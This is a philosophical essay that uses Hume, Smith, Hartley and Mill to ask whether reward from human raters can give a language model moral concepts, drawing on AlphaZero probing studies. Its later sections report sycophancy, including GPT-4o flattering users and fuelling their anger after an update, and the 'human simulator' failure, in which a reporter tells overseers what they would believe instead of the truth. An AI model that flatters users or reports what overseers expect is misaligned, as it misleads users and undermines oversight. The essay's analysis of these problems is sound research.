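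Hume gives two reasons for thinking that simple ideas derive from impressions. First, simple ideas and simple impressions always seem to occur in matching pairs, and the impression always comes first. We teach a child what scarlet is by showing her something scarlet. Second, people who lack an impression also lack the matching idea. Someone born blind has no idea of colours, and nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. *The origin of ideas*, a modernised text of a section from Hume's first *Enquiry*, extends this to feelings. A gentle person cannot form an idea of determined revenge or cruelty, and a selfish one cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. Hume admits that this evidence is less clear, because hardly anyone completely lacks any given human feeling.

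The other ingredient is a special moral impression. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume says that to have the sense of virtue is just to feel a particular kind of satisfaction when contemplating a character. The kind matters because many things please us without being virtuous. Good wine and good music both give pleasure, but the pleasures are different, so nobody calls the wine harmonious. Moral approval also differs from the pleasure of getting what we want, because it arises only when we consider a character in general, without reference to our own interest. People often confuse the two and think an enemy wicked because he opposes them, but a fair-minded person can separate them, just as a good listener can admit that an enemy has a musical voice.

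Hume never lists the steps of his argument against the politicians, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Every simple idea copies an earlier impression.
2. The basic ideas of virtue and vice are simple, and the impressions they copy are distinctive feelings of approval and disapproval.
3. Praise and blame cannot produce these feelings in someone who is otherwise incapable of them. They can only direct the feelings to new objects.
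4. Therefore, praise and blame cannot give anyone their first moral idea.

Even if this conclusion is right, praise and blame could determine most of what a particular society approves of. People might also need some praise and blame to develop their natural capacity, as they need practice to develop an ear for music. Nor does the conclusion imply that we are born knowing what is right. Hume calls it absurd to suppose that nature gave us a separate instinct for each of our countless duties.

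### The missing shade of blue

Hume supplied the best-known counterexample to the copy principle. He describes a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Somebody lays out all the other shades of blue from darkest to lightest, and the man notices a gap. Hume thinks the man could form an idea of the missing shade without ever having seen it, so a simple idea can sometimes arise without its own impression. He then says the case is too unusual to justify changing the general rule.

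That is too hasty, because nothing about the case depends on blue. The same man could presumably fill in a missing musical note or degree of saltiness. The copy principle should therefore say that simple ideas come from impressions either directly or by filling gaps between impressions of the same kind. This weaker principle is still strong enough for Hume's purpose. A woman who had felt mild disapproval of a fib and intense disapproval of a murder might imagine an intermediate degree that she had never felt. But people who had never disapproved of anything would have no impressions to fill a gap between, so they could not form the idea of disapproval, just as the man born blind could not form the idea of a colour.

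A more serious weakness is that Hume defends the principle mainly by challenging anyone who doubts it to produce a simple idea that has no corresponding impression. Two of his later critics thought the idea of right was such an idea.

### Price and Reid on judgement

Richard Price, a Welsh minister, argued in his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) that the understanding is itself a source of simple ideas. When one billiard ball strikes another, our eyes show us only that the second moves after the first. The idea that the first *made* the second move comes, Price thought, from the understanding. He held that we get the ideas of right and wrong in the same way, by perceiving what actions are really like. Pleasure and disgust usually accompany these perceptions, but only as their effects. If moral judgement consisted only of these feelings, no action would be wrong in itself,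 and cruelty would have been a virtue if our nature had led us to enjoy the sight of it.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that moral approval includes a judgement that can be true or false. "He behaved well" is a statement about the man, while "his behaviour gave me a pleasant feeling" is about the speaker. We can deny the first without insulting the speaker, because we only have a different opinion of the man, but to deny the second is to accuse her of lying about her own feelings. Reid was willing to keep the name "moral sense", but he insisted that our senses give us judgements as well as sensations.

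Hume has replies to both. He would say that the idea of causing copies an impression, the expectation we feel once we have often seen one event follow another, so Price's main example is no easier to accept than his conclusion. Hume answers the view that right and wrong are relations discovered by reason with the example of a sapling that overshadows and kills its parent tree. The sapling stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who murders his father, yet nobody blames it. Price could answer that the sapling intends nothing, but Hume thinks an intention only changes how the relation came about.

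Reid's point is harder to answer, partly because Hume's own account of our settled moral judgements gives it some support. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume notes that we feel more for people near to us than for people far away. A man may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he does not conclude that the servant was more admirable. He knows that he would admire Brutus more if he had known him equally well. Hume says that we correct our feelings, or at least our language when the feelings will not change. So a moral judgement can differ from the speaker's present feeling, which is what Reid would expect if it is a judgement. Hume can reply that it still concerns what people would feel from a shared point of view. He also partly agreed with his critics, since in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*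 he suspects that reason and sentiment both contribute to nearly all moral conclusions.

If Price and Reid are correct, the idea of right does not copy a feeling, and Hume's version of the argument fails. But their view does not support Mandeville. Reid says that reasoning about justice with a man who sees nothing as just or unjust is like reasoning about colour with a blind man. We might convince the first man that honesty is in his interest, but not that it is his duty. Reid therefore accepts that praise and blame cannot supply the first moral idea, and disagrees with Hume only about which natural capacity does.

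Reid and Hume would, however, expect different things of a teacher. Reid thought that conscience, like our other powers, grows slowly and needs cultivation. If conscience is a power of judgement, a father who only says "good girl" when his daughter returns a purse has given her little to judge. He would do better to tell her that the purse's owner is poor and will be searching for it. Hume would also recommend telling her this, but because it would make her feel for the owner.

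### Smith's objection to a special sense

Adam Smith, Hutcheson's former student, accepted that moral judgement begins in feeling but denied that we have a special feeling of approval. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he separates the question of what virtue consists in from the question of which power of the mind leads us to value it, and he attacks the moral sense in answering the second question. Smith argued that anger is recognisable as the same feeling whether its object is a man or a dog, but that approval varies much more. What we feel about a tender action is quite unlike what we feel about a daring one, and horror at cruelty does not resemble contempt for meanness. Smith also found it odd that so important a feeling had no name in any language, since "moral sense" was a recent coinage. According to Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, Hutcheson had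 already suggested that people doubt the internal senses partly because these have no common names, as seeing and hearing do.

Smith also objects that we can judge the moral sense itself. Hutcheson had said that calling this faculty virtuous or vicious makes no more sense than calling our sight black or white. Smith thinks that if we saw a man cheering at the cruel execution of an innocent person, we would call his reaction itself depraved, and that this would not be absurd. People do seem to judge one another's approval, and an account of moral ideas has to allow for that.

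Smith relies on sympathy instead of a moral sense. We imagine ourselves in another person's position, and if we would feel as he does, we approve of his feeling. Our approval also comes from sharing the gratitude of people he has helped, noticing that he has followed general rules, and taking pleasure in conduct that fits into a useful system. Smith is willing to attribute any approval these sources don't explain to a moral sense, provided that someone can say exactly what that remainder is.

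If Smith is right, the second premise is false, because the ideas of virtue and vice have no single impression to copy. But this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because politicians did not invent sympathy either, and Smith thinks custom has only limited power over our moral judgements. Custom had led even Plato and Aristotle to accept the exposure of unwanted infants, but Smith says no custom will ever reconcile us to the character of Nero. A society can grow used to one terrible practice, he argues, but it could not survive for a moment if all its conduct were equally bad. Hume is closer to Smith than to Hutcheson here, because he too derives approval from sympathy.

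Smith gives other people's reactions a role that Hutcheson had neglected. He says that someone who grew up entirely alone would no more think about whether her character was good than about whether her face was beautiful, because she would need society as a mirror. But he thinks our first moral criticisms are of other people, and that we examine ourselves only after discovering that they criticise us too. So blame may first make a child consider her own conduct, but by then she is already judging other people's. Smith also distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it, which would make little sense if the idea of merit came from praise.

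### A moral sense built by association

Hutcheson, Hume and Smith all assume that the capacity for moral approval comes before education, although education improves it. David Hartley, an English physician, denied this in his *Observations on Man* (1749). He accepted that ideas come from sensations, but held that sensations and ideas that repeatedly occur together fuse into new ones, and that the moral sense forms in this way. The compound may not resemble its ingredients, just as a compound medicine has its own taste, in which we cannot detect the separate drugs.

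Associationist writers held that praise and blame help to form the moral sense. Adults tell children that the virtues are good, beautiful and worthy of reward, and that the vices are hateful and shameful. Children already have pleasant and unpleasant associations with these words, and because they trust the adults, they transfer those associations to the virtues and vices. Other pleasures later strengthen the association with virtue, including those of sympathy, of benefiting from other people's virtue and of religious hope. Eventually the child takes pleasure in honesty without thinking about any of these things. These writers liked to compare this to the way people first want money for what it buys and may end up wanting it for itself.

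John Stuart Mill defended a similar view a century later. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he says he believes moral feelings are acquired but still natural, as speaking and building cities are. He thought early training could give almost any rule, however absurd or harmful, the authority of conscience. His *System of Logic* (1843) explains how something acquired could seem simple. If the colours of the spectrum pass before our eyes quickly enough, we see white. Mill says the colours *generate* white rather than compose it, and he thought ideas could combine in the same way.

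This objection is to the assumption that moral approval is simple and original, not to the copy principle. If approval is a compound, the pleasure of praise could be one of its elements, and praise would then help create the feeling as well as direct it to new objects. Hutcheson's orphan example does not settle the matter, since Hartley can reply that a lifetime of associations is too strong for one bribe to undo. Introspection cannot settle it either, because both sides expect adult approval to *seem* simple.

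Hutcheson might still ask whether association has ever produced a new idea. The miser is not a clear example, because he has transferred an old pleasure to a new object and need not have any idea that other people lack. If children learn to love honesty in the same way, their enjoyment of it does not explain why they think a liar deserves blame. Hartley's description of teaching has a related difficulty. Children must already associate something with the word "worthy" before adults can use it to recommend a virtue. If they associate only pleasure with the word, Hartley still has to explain how they come to understand it as *deserving*. If they associate desert with it, they had the moral idea before the adults taught them.

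Mill's definition of wrong raises the same problem. He says that to call an action wrong is to imply that a person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by public opinion or by his own conscience. Children certainly learn about punishment from experience. But the definition also contains "ought", and a child who learns only which actions bring punishment has not learned which actions ought to be punished. Mill could reply that "ought" here expresses another compound feeling, perhaps resentment widened by sympathy. He would then have to explain how ordinary resentment becomes the thought that somebody deserves to suffer for what he did, and the comparison with white light does not explain this.

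Even on this theory, praise alone cannot create moral ideas. Hartley needs children to be able to feel pleasure and pain, trust adults and share other people's feelings. Mill says that wholly artificial moral associations tend to dissolve when people think about them, and that those in favour of the general happiness would dissolve too if our natural desire to live in unity with others did not support them. Nature must therefore supply some of the materials, but Hume's argument does not establish that moral approval has to be one of them. It is difficult for him to insist on this because he explains approval as a product of sympathy, and sharing someone's pain is not yet a moral judgement. Since he allows that a moral feeling can grow out of something that is not moral, he needs evidence that sympathy can produce one without praise and blame.

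Hume offers some evidence in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, where he says that no nation, and no person in any nation, has ever entirely lacked moral sentiments. We should expect this if moral sentiments are natural. But Hume also observes that parents teach their children from earliest infancy to think honesty honourable and its opposite base, so nearly all the people he has in mind had grown up with praise and blame as well.

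## Does the moral sense argument apply to a model trained by raters?

Hutcheson and Hume argued that praise and blame can direct moral approval to new objects but cannot give anyone a first moral idea. If the same is true of raters' scores, preference-based training cannot give a language model a moral concept it lacked, and the creation hypothesis is false. But Hutcheson and Hume were writing about people, and some of their premises do not transfer easily to a neural network.

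### Raters in place of politicians

In Mandeville's story, politicians decide what to call honourable, and parents and neighbours give the praise. Developers and raters divide the work similarly. OpenAI told its contractors what to look for in a reply, the contractors ranked the replies, and the model was trained with reward in place of praise.

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) makes part of this comparison, though it draws on Aristotle rather than Hume. It likens self-praise to positive reward in reinforcement learning and self-scolding to negative reward. They are alike in how they affect later conduct. But a person who scolds herself for lying has already judged that she did wrong, whereas a model can receive a negative reward without having made any such judgement.

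Praise and reward also work differently. Praise only influences people who want it, which is why Mandeville had to start from pride. Reward does not depend on the model wanting anything, because the algorithm changes the weights directly. Praise also comes in words, and Hume's complaint was that "honourable" would mean nothing to people who had never approved of anyone. A score contains no words to misunderstand, so his argument needs restating. One version is:

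1. A model can acquire a moral concept only from something that already has moral content.
2. A reward is a single number and has no moral content.
3. Training on rewards only makes some of the model's possible replies more likely and others less likely.
4. Therefore, training on rewards cannot give a model its first moral concept.

Neither Hutcheson nor Hume made this argument, and theirs could be adapted in other ways. The argument about models is compatible with both the connection hypothesis and the case-by-case hypothesis. Someone who rejects it has to explain where else the concept could come from. For example, the reward might itself be a kind of approval, or the concept might build up from many rewarded cases. Someone who accepts it can still say that the model got the concept from human writing.

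### Reward as an impression of approval

According to Hume's copy principle, a person's first idea of virtue copies a feeling of approval that she has had. Hume adds, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, that when the idea of a pleasure returns, it produces new impressions, such as desire and hope. Both processes occur in someone who has already perceived something.

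Standard preference-based training involves no such perception. The shop's chatbot may get a low score for its false promise about the parcel, but the score is not part of its input text. When the next customer asks about a parcel, the network has changed, but it has no record of the score that changed it. Similarly, if a doctor could make a patient politer by adjusting her brain under anaesthetic after each rude remark, the patient would wake up politer without having felt anyone's disapproval, so she would have no impression of disapproval to copy.

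Developers could add the scores to the text. The chatbot would then have the information that a rater gave its reply a low score, but having that information is not the same as feeling disapproval.

A more promising suggestion is that training leaves behind an internal state that serves some of the functions of an impression. A network trained on rewards might come to estimate, as it writes, how well a reply will score, and the estimate might steer it away from low-scoring replies much as uneasiness steers a person. But this would still be the wrong kind of impression. Moral approval, for Hume, is a distinctive kind of pleasure, whereas a reward is a single total in which two points for elegant prose count the same as two points for honesty. An internal state that tracked this total would be more like pleasure in general, and the model would need some other way to separate moral faults from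 faults of style.

The raters do have impressions. One may be indignant at the false promise about the parcel, but only her ranking reaches the reward model.

### Moral ideas from human writing

A model might get the idea of wrongness second-hand from people other than its raters. Its pretraining text includes complaints, confessions, sermons and novels, in which people approve and disapprove of one another and explain why.

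Hume would probably object that words cannot convey a simple idea to somebody who has never had the corresponding impression. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, reject the view of concepts behind this objection. They think a concept consists of relations, so the concept *fairness* is everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. A child acquires it by linking the word to norms, effort and reward, and she invokes all those links when she says "That's unfair!" Text contains these links too, so Pock and colleagues conclude that a base model already has the concept. In their view, training on preferences then "chisels away" the base model's many moral systems and leaves the values of the people who trained it.

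This conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a concept. If a concept is just a set of links between signs, a system that reproduces the links has the concept almost automatically. A follower of Hutcheson would reject that definition. Pock and colleagues also assume that the training text represents society faithfully, though they admit that it often doesn't. For example, it contains little from cultures with strong oral traditions.

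*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) describes agents for text-based games that have what it calls an artificial conscience. The researchers further trained a language model on a collection of everyday moral judgements. They then gave it each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I", and it scored how immoral the action was. The agents therefore got their moral standard from a text-trained model rather than from the game's rewards. But because this further training used moral judgements, the experiment does not show how much of that standard the model could have learned from its original training text alone.

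If a model gets its moral concepts from text, Hume and Mandeville would each be partly right about it. Raters' scores would only redirect a concept the model already had, which fits Hume's account. But the concept would have come from other people's words of praise and blame, which is closer to Mandeville's.

### Building a concept from many rewarded cases

Hartley thought that the moral sense is a compound of many simpler associations. A language model might form a similar compound when raters mark down insults, cruel jokes, forged references and false claims about shipments. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so the adjustments for these cases affect one another. The adjustments might eventually produce a single internal feature (a pattern of activity that the network computes and then uses) that responds to all of these cases. The feature need not resemble any particular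 reward.

A low score for one action will only affect another if the network already treats the two as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), an agent chose among 50 actions described in short phrases, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and its rewards were people's ratings of how moral the actions were. The researchers also asked people how similar the actions were, and used the answers to measure how closely the internal representations of several language models matched human ones. If an agent represents collecting illegal items as similar to smuggling, it can apply a low reward for the first to the second. If it represents the action mainly as an errand at the post office, it may instead apply the low reward to harmless errands there, such as buying stamps. In a language model, these similarities come largely from text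 rather than from the rewards, which rank the actions.

Researchers can also build in some of the structure by hand. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent learned its theory of moral reasons from a moral judge's feedback. The agent was already designed to make decisions based on reasons, so the feedback taught it which reasons to recognise without having to supply the notion of a reason. This is close to Hume's view, except that the designers provided what he thought nature must. The paper does not show that rewards would have failed to produce this structure without the designers' help.

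### Does training only reweight what is already there?

The third premise of the restated argument seems to follow from the reweighting formula, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β). No reward can raise a starting probability of zero, so it may seem that training can only choose among replies the starting model could already give.

However, the formula does not rule out any reply, because a language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero. Suppose the starting model would write a certain reply once in 10³⁰ attempts, and this reply scores 4 points more than any other. If β is 1, the reward multiplies the reply's odds by about 55, and it remains practically impossible. If β is 0.05, the factor is e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, and the reply becomes almost certain.

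Real training is more limited than this. The algorithm scores only the replies that the model writes, and at first the model would never write this one. It could learn to do so only in stages, if slightly better replies appeared often enough to be rewarded and rewarding them made even better ones more likely. This is a good practical reason to expect a short training run to rely mostly on what the starting model already does, but it does not prove that training can never add a concept.

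Being able to produce a sentence is also very different from understanding it. A program that types letters at random has a tiny chance of producing a good essay on the ethics of deception. In principle, we could use a philosophy teacher's marks to reweight its output until it wrote such essays regularly, but nobody would say that the program had the concept of deception before the reweighting.

The formula gives the best probabilities for a given set of rewards, but it does not describe how a network computes them. Suppose a base model could not tell a lie from an honest mistake, and raters consistently marked down lies but not mistakes. To make lies rare in reply to new prompts, the trained network would have to distinguish the two, so it would need an internal feature that the base model lacked. The information for this feature would come from the rewards, which are in the formula but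 do not come from the base model.

However, the raters may not provide enough information for this. If we ignore ties, there are 362,880 ways to rank nine replies, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information. The rankings for the roughly 33,000 prompts in OpenAI's experiment therefore carried at most about 76 kilobytes, about as much as 13,000 words of plain text. That seems very little for building a general moral concept from nothing, although a game-playing program has acquired sophisticated concepts of another kind from an even simpler signal, after far more practice.

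### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi. It starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes in a chess position and returns a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before each move, a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search preferred and the final result. Apart from the rules of chess, the only outside information AlphaZero gets is who won.

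In one respect, AlphaZero's training also just reweights moves. The untrained network gives White's 20 possible opening moves roughly equal probabilities. After a million training steps, according to the preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), its choice is about as varied as if it were picking evenly among seven or eight moves.

In the published version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They programmed 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as king safety, or how well a king is protected from attack. They trained probes to predict these concepts from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games, and tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. For comparison,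 they also trained probes on the raw board, the untrained network and random labels.

Many concepts were barely detectable until about 32,000 training steps, after which the probes quickly became more accurate. The probes for Stockfish's overall score of a position did surprisingly well, accounting for more than 75% of the variation in the score after ten layers of the network from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run with different random weights gave similar results.

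McGrath and colleagues also used six Stockfish scores to predict AlphaZero's forecasts of the result. Material, meaning the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he had seen these numbers. He thought the version at 64,000 steps was better than the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better in unbalanced positions. His assessment, which he based on AlphaZero's play rather than on probes, roughly agrees with the statistics.

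McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might detect something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. They also could not recover some concepts well, especially those about pawns, and as AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's score for threats less closely.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) raises a further doubt with a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, one method's accuracy at detecting a well-placed knight fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the program relies on memorised patterns, and its much weaker play at Chess960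 supports this. But they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, and the probes were trained on ordinary chess, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the probes.

AlphaZero also seems to have learned things that chess players did not know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without human labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same position, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that consistently separated the two. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI agent learn and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, most players would use a rook to keep attacking a weakened king, but AlphaZero withdraws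 its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

Schut and colleagues then showed examples of these concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters seemed to get better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions involving the same concepts. This was a before-and-after comparison of four people, so practice might explain some of the improvement. But the result makes it harder to argue that the probes found human concepts only because the researchers were looking for them.

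### Learning *wrong* the way AlphaZero learned king safety

AlphaZero was never rewarded for protecting its king, but if the probes are right, it came to represent king safety because players with exposed kings tend to lose, and tracking king safety helps a network predict results. A win or a loss contains no mention of king safety, just as a rater's score contains no mention of wrongness. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence against the general principle behind the restated argument, that a learner can get a concept only from something that already contains it.

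Hume could accept everything the chess experiments found. King safety looks like a complex idea, and AlphaZero only had to combine its parts (pieces, squares and legal moves), which are all in the network's input or in the rules. If *wrong* is a simple idea, as Hume and Price believed, chess does not show that a reward could produce it. If it is a compound, as Hartley and Mill believed, a model might build it from notions such as harm, deceit and consent, if it had those notions and combining them helped it earn rewards. AlphaZero makes Hartley's view more plausible for machines, but it does not settle the eighteenth-century dispute about whether the idea of wrongness has parts.

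The rewards also differ, because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas a rater's score may be mistaken. Playing chess well never requires judging that a position counted as checkmate but should not have. If a chatbot learned *wrong* exactly as AlphaZero learned king safety, it would become good at predicting low scores, but it is not obvious that this would ever allow it to question them, as someone with a moral concept can.

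AlphaZero also learned from far more data. Each training step used 4,096 positions, so the network had processed about 130 million, including repeats, by the time most of the concepts began to appear. It faced no penalty for moving away from its starting weights, which were random and not worth preserving. Preference-based training is usually much shorter, and the penalty for drift discourages large changes.

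Even if training on rewards could create a moral concept, it may have little need to do so in a chatbot. AlphaZero had to develop a concept of king safety because it started from random weights. If a base model can already tell lies from honest mistakes, a fairly small adjustment could connect that distinction to its replies and raise its scores long before training had built a new one. The creation hypothesis would be more plausible for a model trained on raters' scores without any human text. But that model would begin by writing gibberish, so its raters would find no lies or broken promises to mark down.

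## Would training teach what is wrong, or what raters disapprove of?

If preference-based training teaches a language model a general concept, and not just a collection of separate habits, that concept might be wrongness or it might be rater disapproval. These are hard to tell apart because raters usually mark down replies that really are wrong, such as a false promise about a parcel. The two concepts differ only where raters make mistakes or have no settled view.

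### Praise and praiseworthiness

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody ever gives it. He thinks a woman who wears make-up should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion, and that a man whom people applaud for something he did not do should feel that they are applauding somebody else. Undeserved blame hurts even people who know they are innocent. Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for murdering his son. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe he was guilty.

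Smith thinks that a desire for approval alone would only make people want to seem fit for society, leading them "to the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice".

Raters' scores measure approval, and *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), an essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, concedes that a model trained on them learns to be praised rather than to be praiseworthy. But it adds that Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined fair-minded observer by whom we judge ourselves, also grows out of a desire for praise and later becomes independent of it. Smith's own text only partly supports this. He says that the love of praiseworthiness does not come entirely from the love of praise, and that the love of praise seems to come largely from the love of praiseworthiness. We admire certain people, want to be like them, and then treat other people's praise as evidence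 that we have succeeded. On this account, a learner must already admire something before she can learn anything about her own merit from praise.

### Fifty misled comparisons

Suppose the shop's developers collect 1,000 comparisons, each between a morally better reply and a worse one. The raters choose the better reply 950 times. In the other 50 comparisons, they choose the worse reply because it flatters the customer. For example, a customer boasts that he wore a coat for a month and then returned it as new. One reply tells him that this was dishonest, the other congratulates him on being a clever shopper, and the raters prefer the congratulations. A model that tracks what is right matches 950 of the raters' choices, while a model that tracks what raters approve of matches all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the raters, so it favours the model that tracks approval.

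Collecting more comparisons in the same way would not help, because 100,000 comparisons would include about 5,000 in which the rater was misled. Checking raters against each other would not help either if they all like the same flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about biases from raters' shared working conditions. These may affect many raters in the same way, so the usual agreement checks do not remove them.

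If the 50 errors instead came from tired raters clicking the wrong button, nothing about the replies would predict them, and both models would match about 95% of the choices on new comparisons. A network could memorise the 50 exceptions, but it would gain almost nothing, because listing them takes about 282 bits and a rule that is correct 95% of the time leaves only about 286 bits of information in 1,000 labels unexplained. By contrast, "the flattering reply always wins" would explain all 50 errors if flattery caused them, and it is a very short addition for a model that can already recognise flattery. Networks don't literally count bits, but they tend to learn simple patterns more readily than long lists of exceptions.

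A defender of preference-based training can reply that *wrong* may be easier to learn than the raters' mistakes, because pretraining text discusses right and wrong at length but contains nothing about these raters. Revel and colleagues provide slight support for this. They asked another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to label the replies in their dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training on their choices, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. Both models may have learned it from text. But Revel and colleagues also attribute part of the disagreement to noisy labels, and a model that had learned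 only what raters approve of would ignore random errors too.

The reply also has a weakness. Pretraining text contains plenty of flattery and advice on pleasing customers, so *what this person would like to hear* may be as easy to learn from text as *wrong*. A model could also keep an accurate notion of wrongness, add a separate bonus for flattery, and still match all 1,000 choices. To distinguish this model from one that predicts approval in general, developers would need cases where raters make a different kind of mistake. For instance, if the raters know nothing about consumer law, a model that predicts their approval would tell customers whatever sounds plausible about refunds, but a bonus for flattery alone would not lead a model to do this.

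### When raters cannot judge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who have watched the footage. The reporter might learn to translate what the system knows into plain English. It might instead become a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in training as long as the footage is not misleading. But if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator will say that the diamond is safe.

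Christiano and his colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, hoping that translating would be simpler than simulating a person. They found that this could fail if the system represented the world very differently from how we do, since translating would then be complicated too. This is less worrying for a language model judging everyday lies and broken promises, because it learned to represent them from human writing.

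In another way, though, the moral problem is harder. Better cameras would show whether the diamond was there, and raters who knew more about the parcel or the coat would correct some of their mistakes. But if all the raters share a moral prejudice, more facts may not change their minds. A model might learn to predict what *well-informed* raters would disapprove of, which is close to Smith's idea of how people would regard us if they knew the truth. It would avoid mistakes that come from ignorance but still repeat the raters' prejudice.

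The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a further problem at a talk by Brian Christian, who wrote the AI book *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described an early experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. According to the transcript in *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF*, Paul pointed out that this worked because the raters already knew what a backflip was. She was more concerned about radically new things, such as a pandemic or the internet, which could invalidate earlier judgements about what is better. In reply, Christian discussed models that estimate their own uncertainty. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that is none of them.

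Paul's question shows that *wrong* and *disapproved of by raters* can differ even if the raters have never made a mistake. Suppose customers start sending their own AI agents to haggle with the shop's chatbot, and no rater has ever considered whether it may bluff another program. A chatbot with the concept *wrong* could check whether the bluff deceives the person who sent the agent. A chatbot that only predicts approval would have to guess from cases that may not be relevant. One commenter on the transcript argued that the same kind of training can teach a model to ask questions when it is confused about people's preferences. Another commenter replied that the model would also have to recognize when it should be confused.

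### Evidence from sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

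The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier OpenAI post admitting that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is what we would expect if training had made the model seek approval. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

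In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. With light training, this happens if replies that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If agreeing earns 1 extra point and β is 1, the reweighting formula raises an agreement rate of 20% to 40%, but a rate of 1% to only 2.7%.

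Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic, while on the rest it made the model less so. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most questions, as they would if they rewarded a mixture of accuracy and agreeableness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up, because they may share the mistake they are rating.

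Preference data on personal advice is harder to interpret. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these measures count warmth as sycophancy. If so, the raters may have liked kind replies, which would not be a moral mistake.

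### Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

If sycophancy came mainly from raters' mistakes, it should rise sharply during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's stated opinions, and flattered or spared the user when giving personal advice. Averaging their results over the three models gives these rates:

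| Test | Base model | After imitation training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters or spares the user in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

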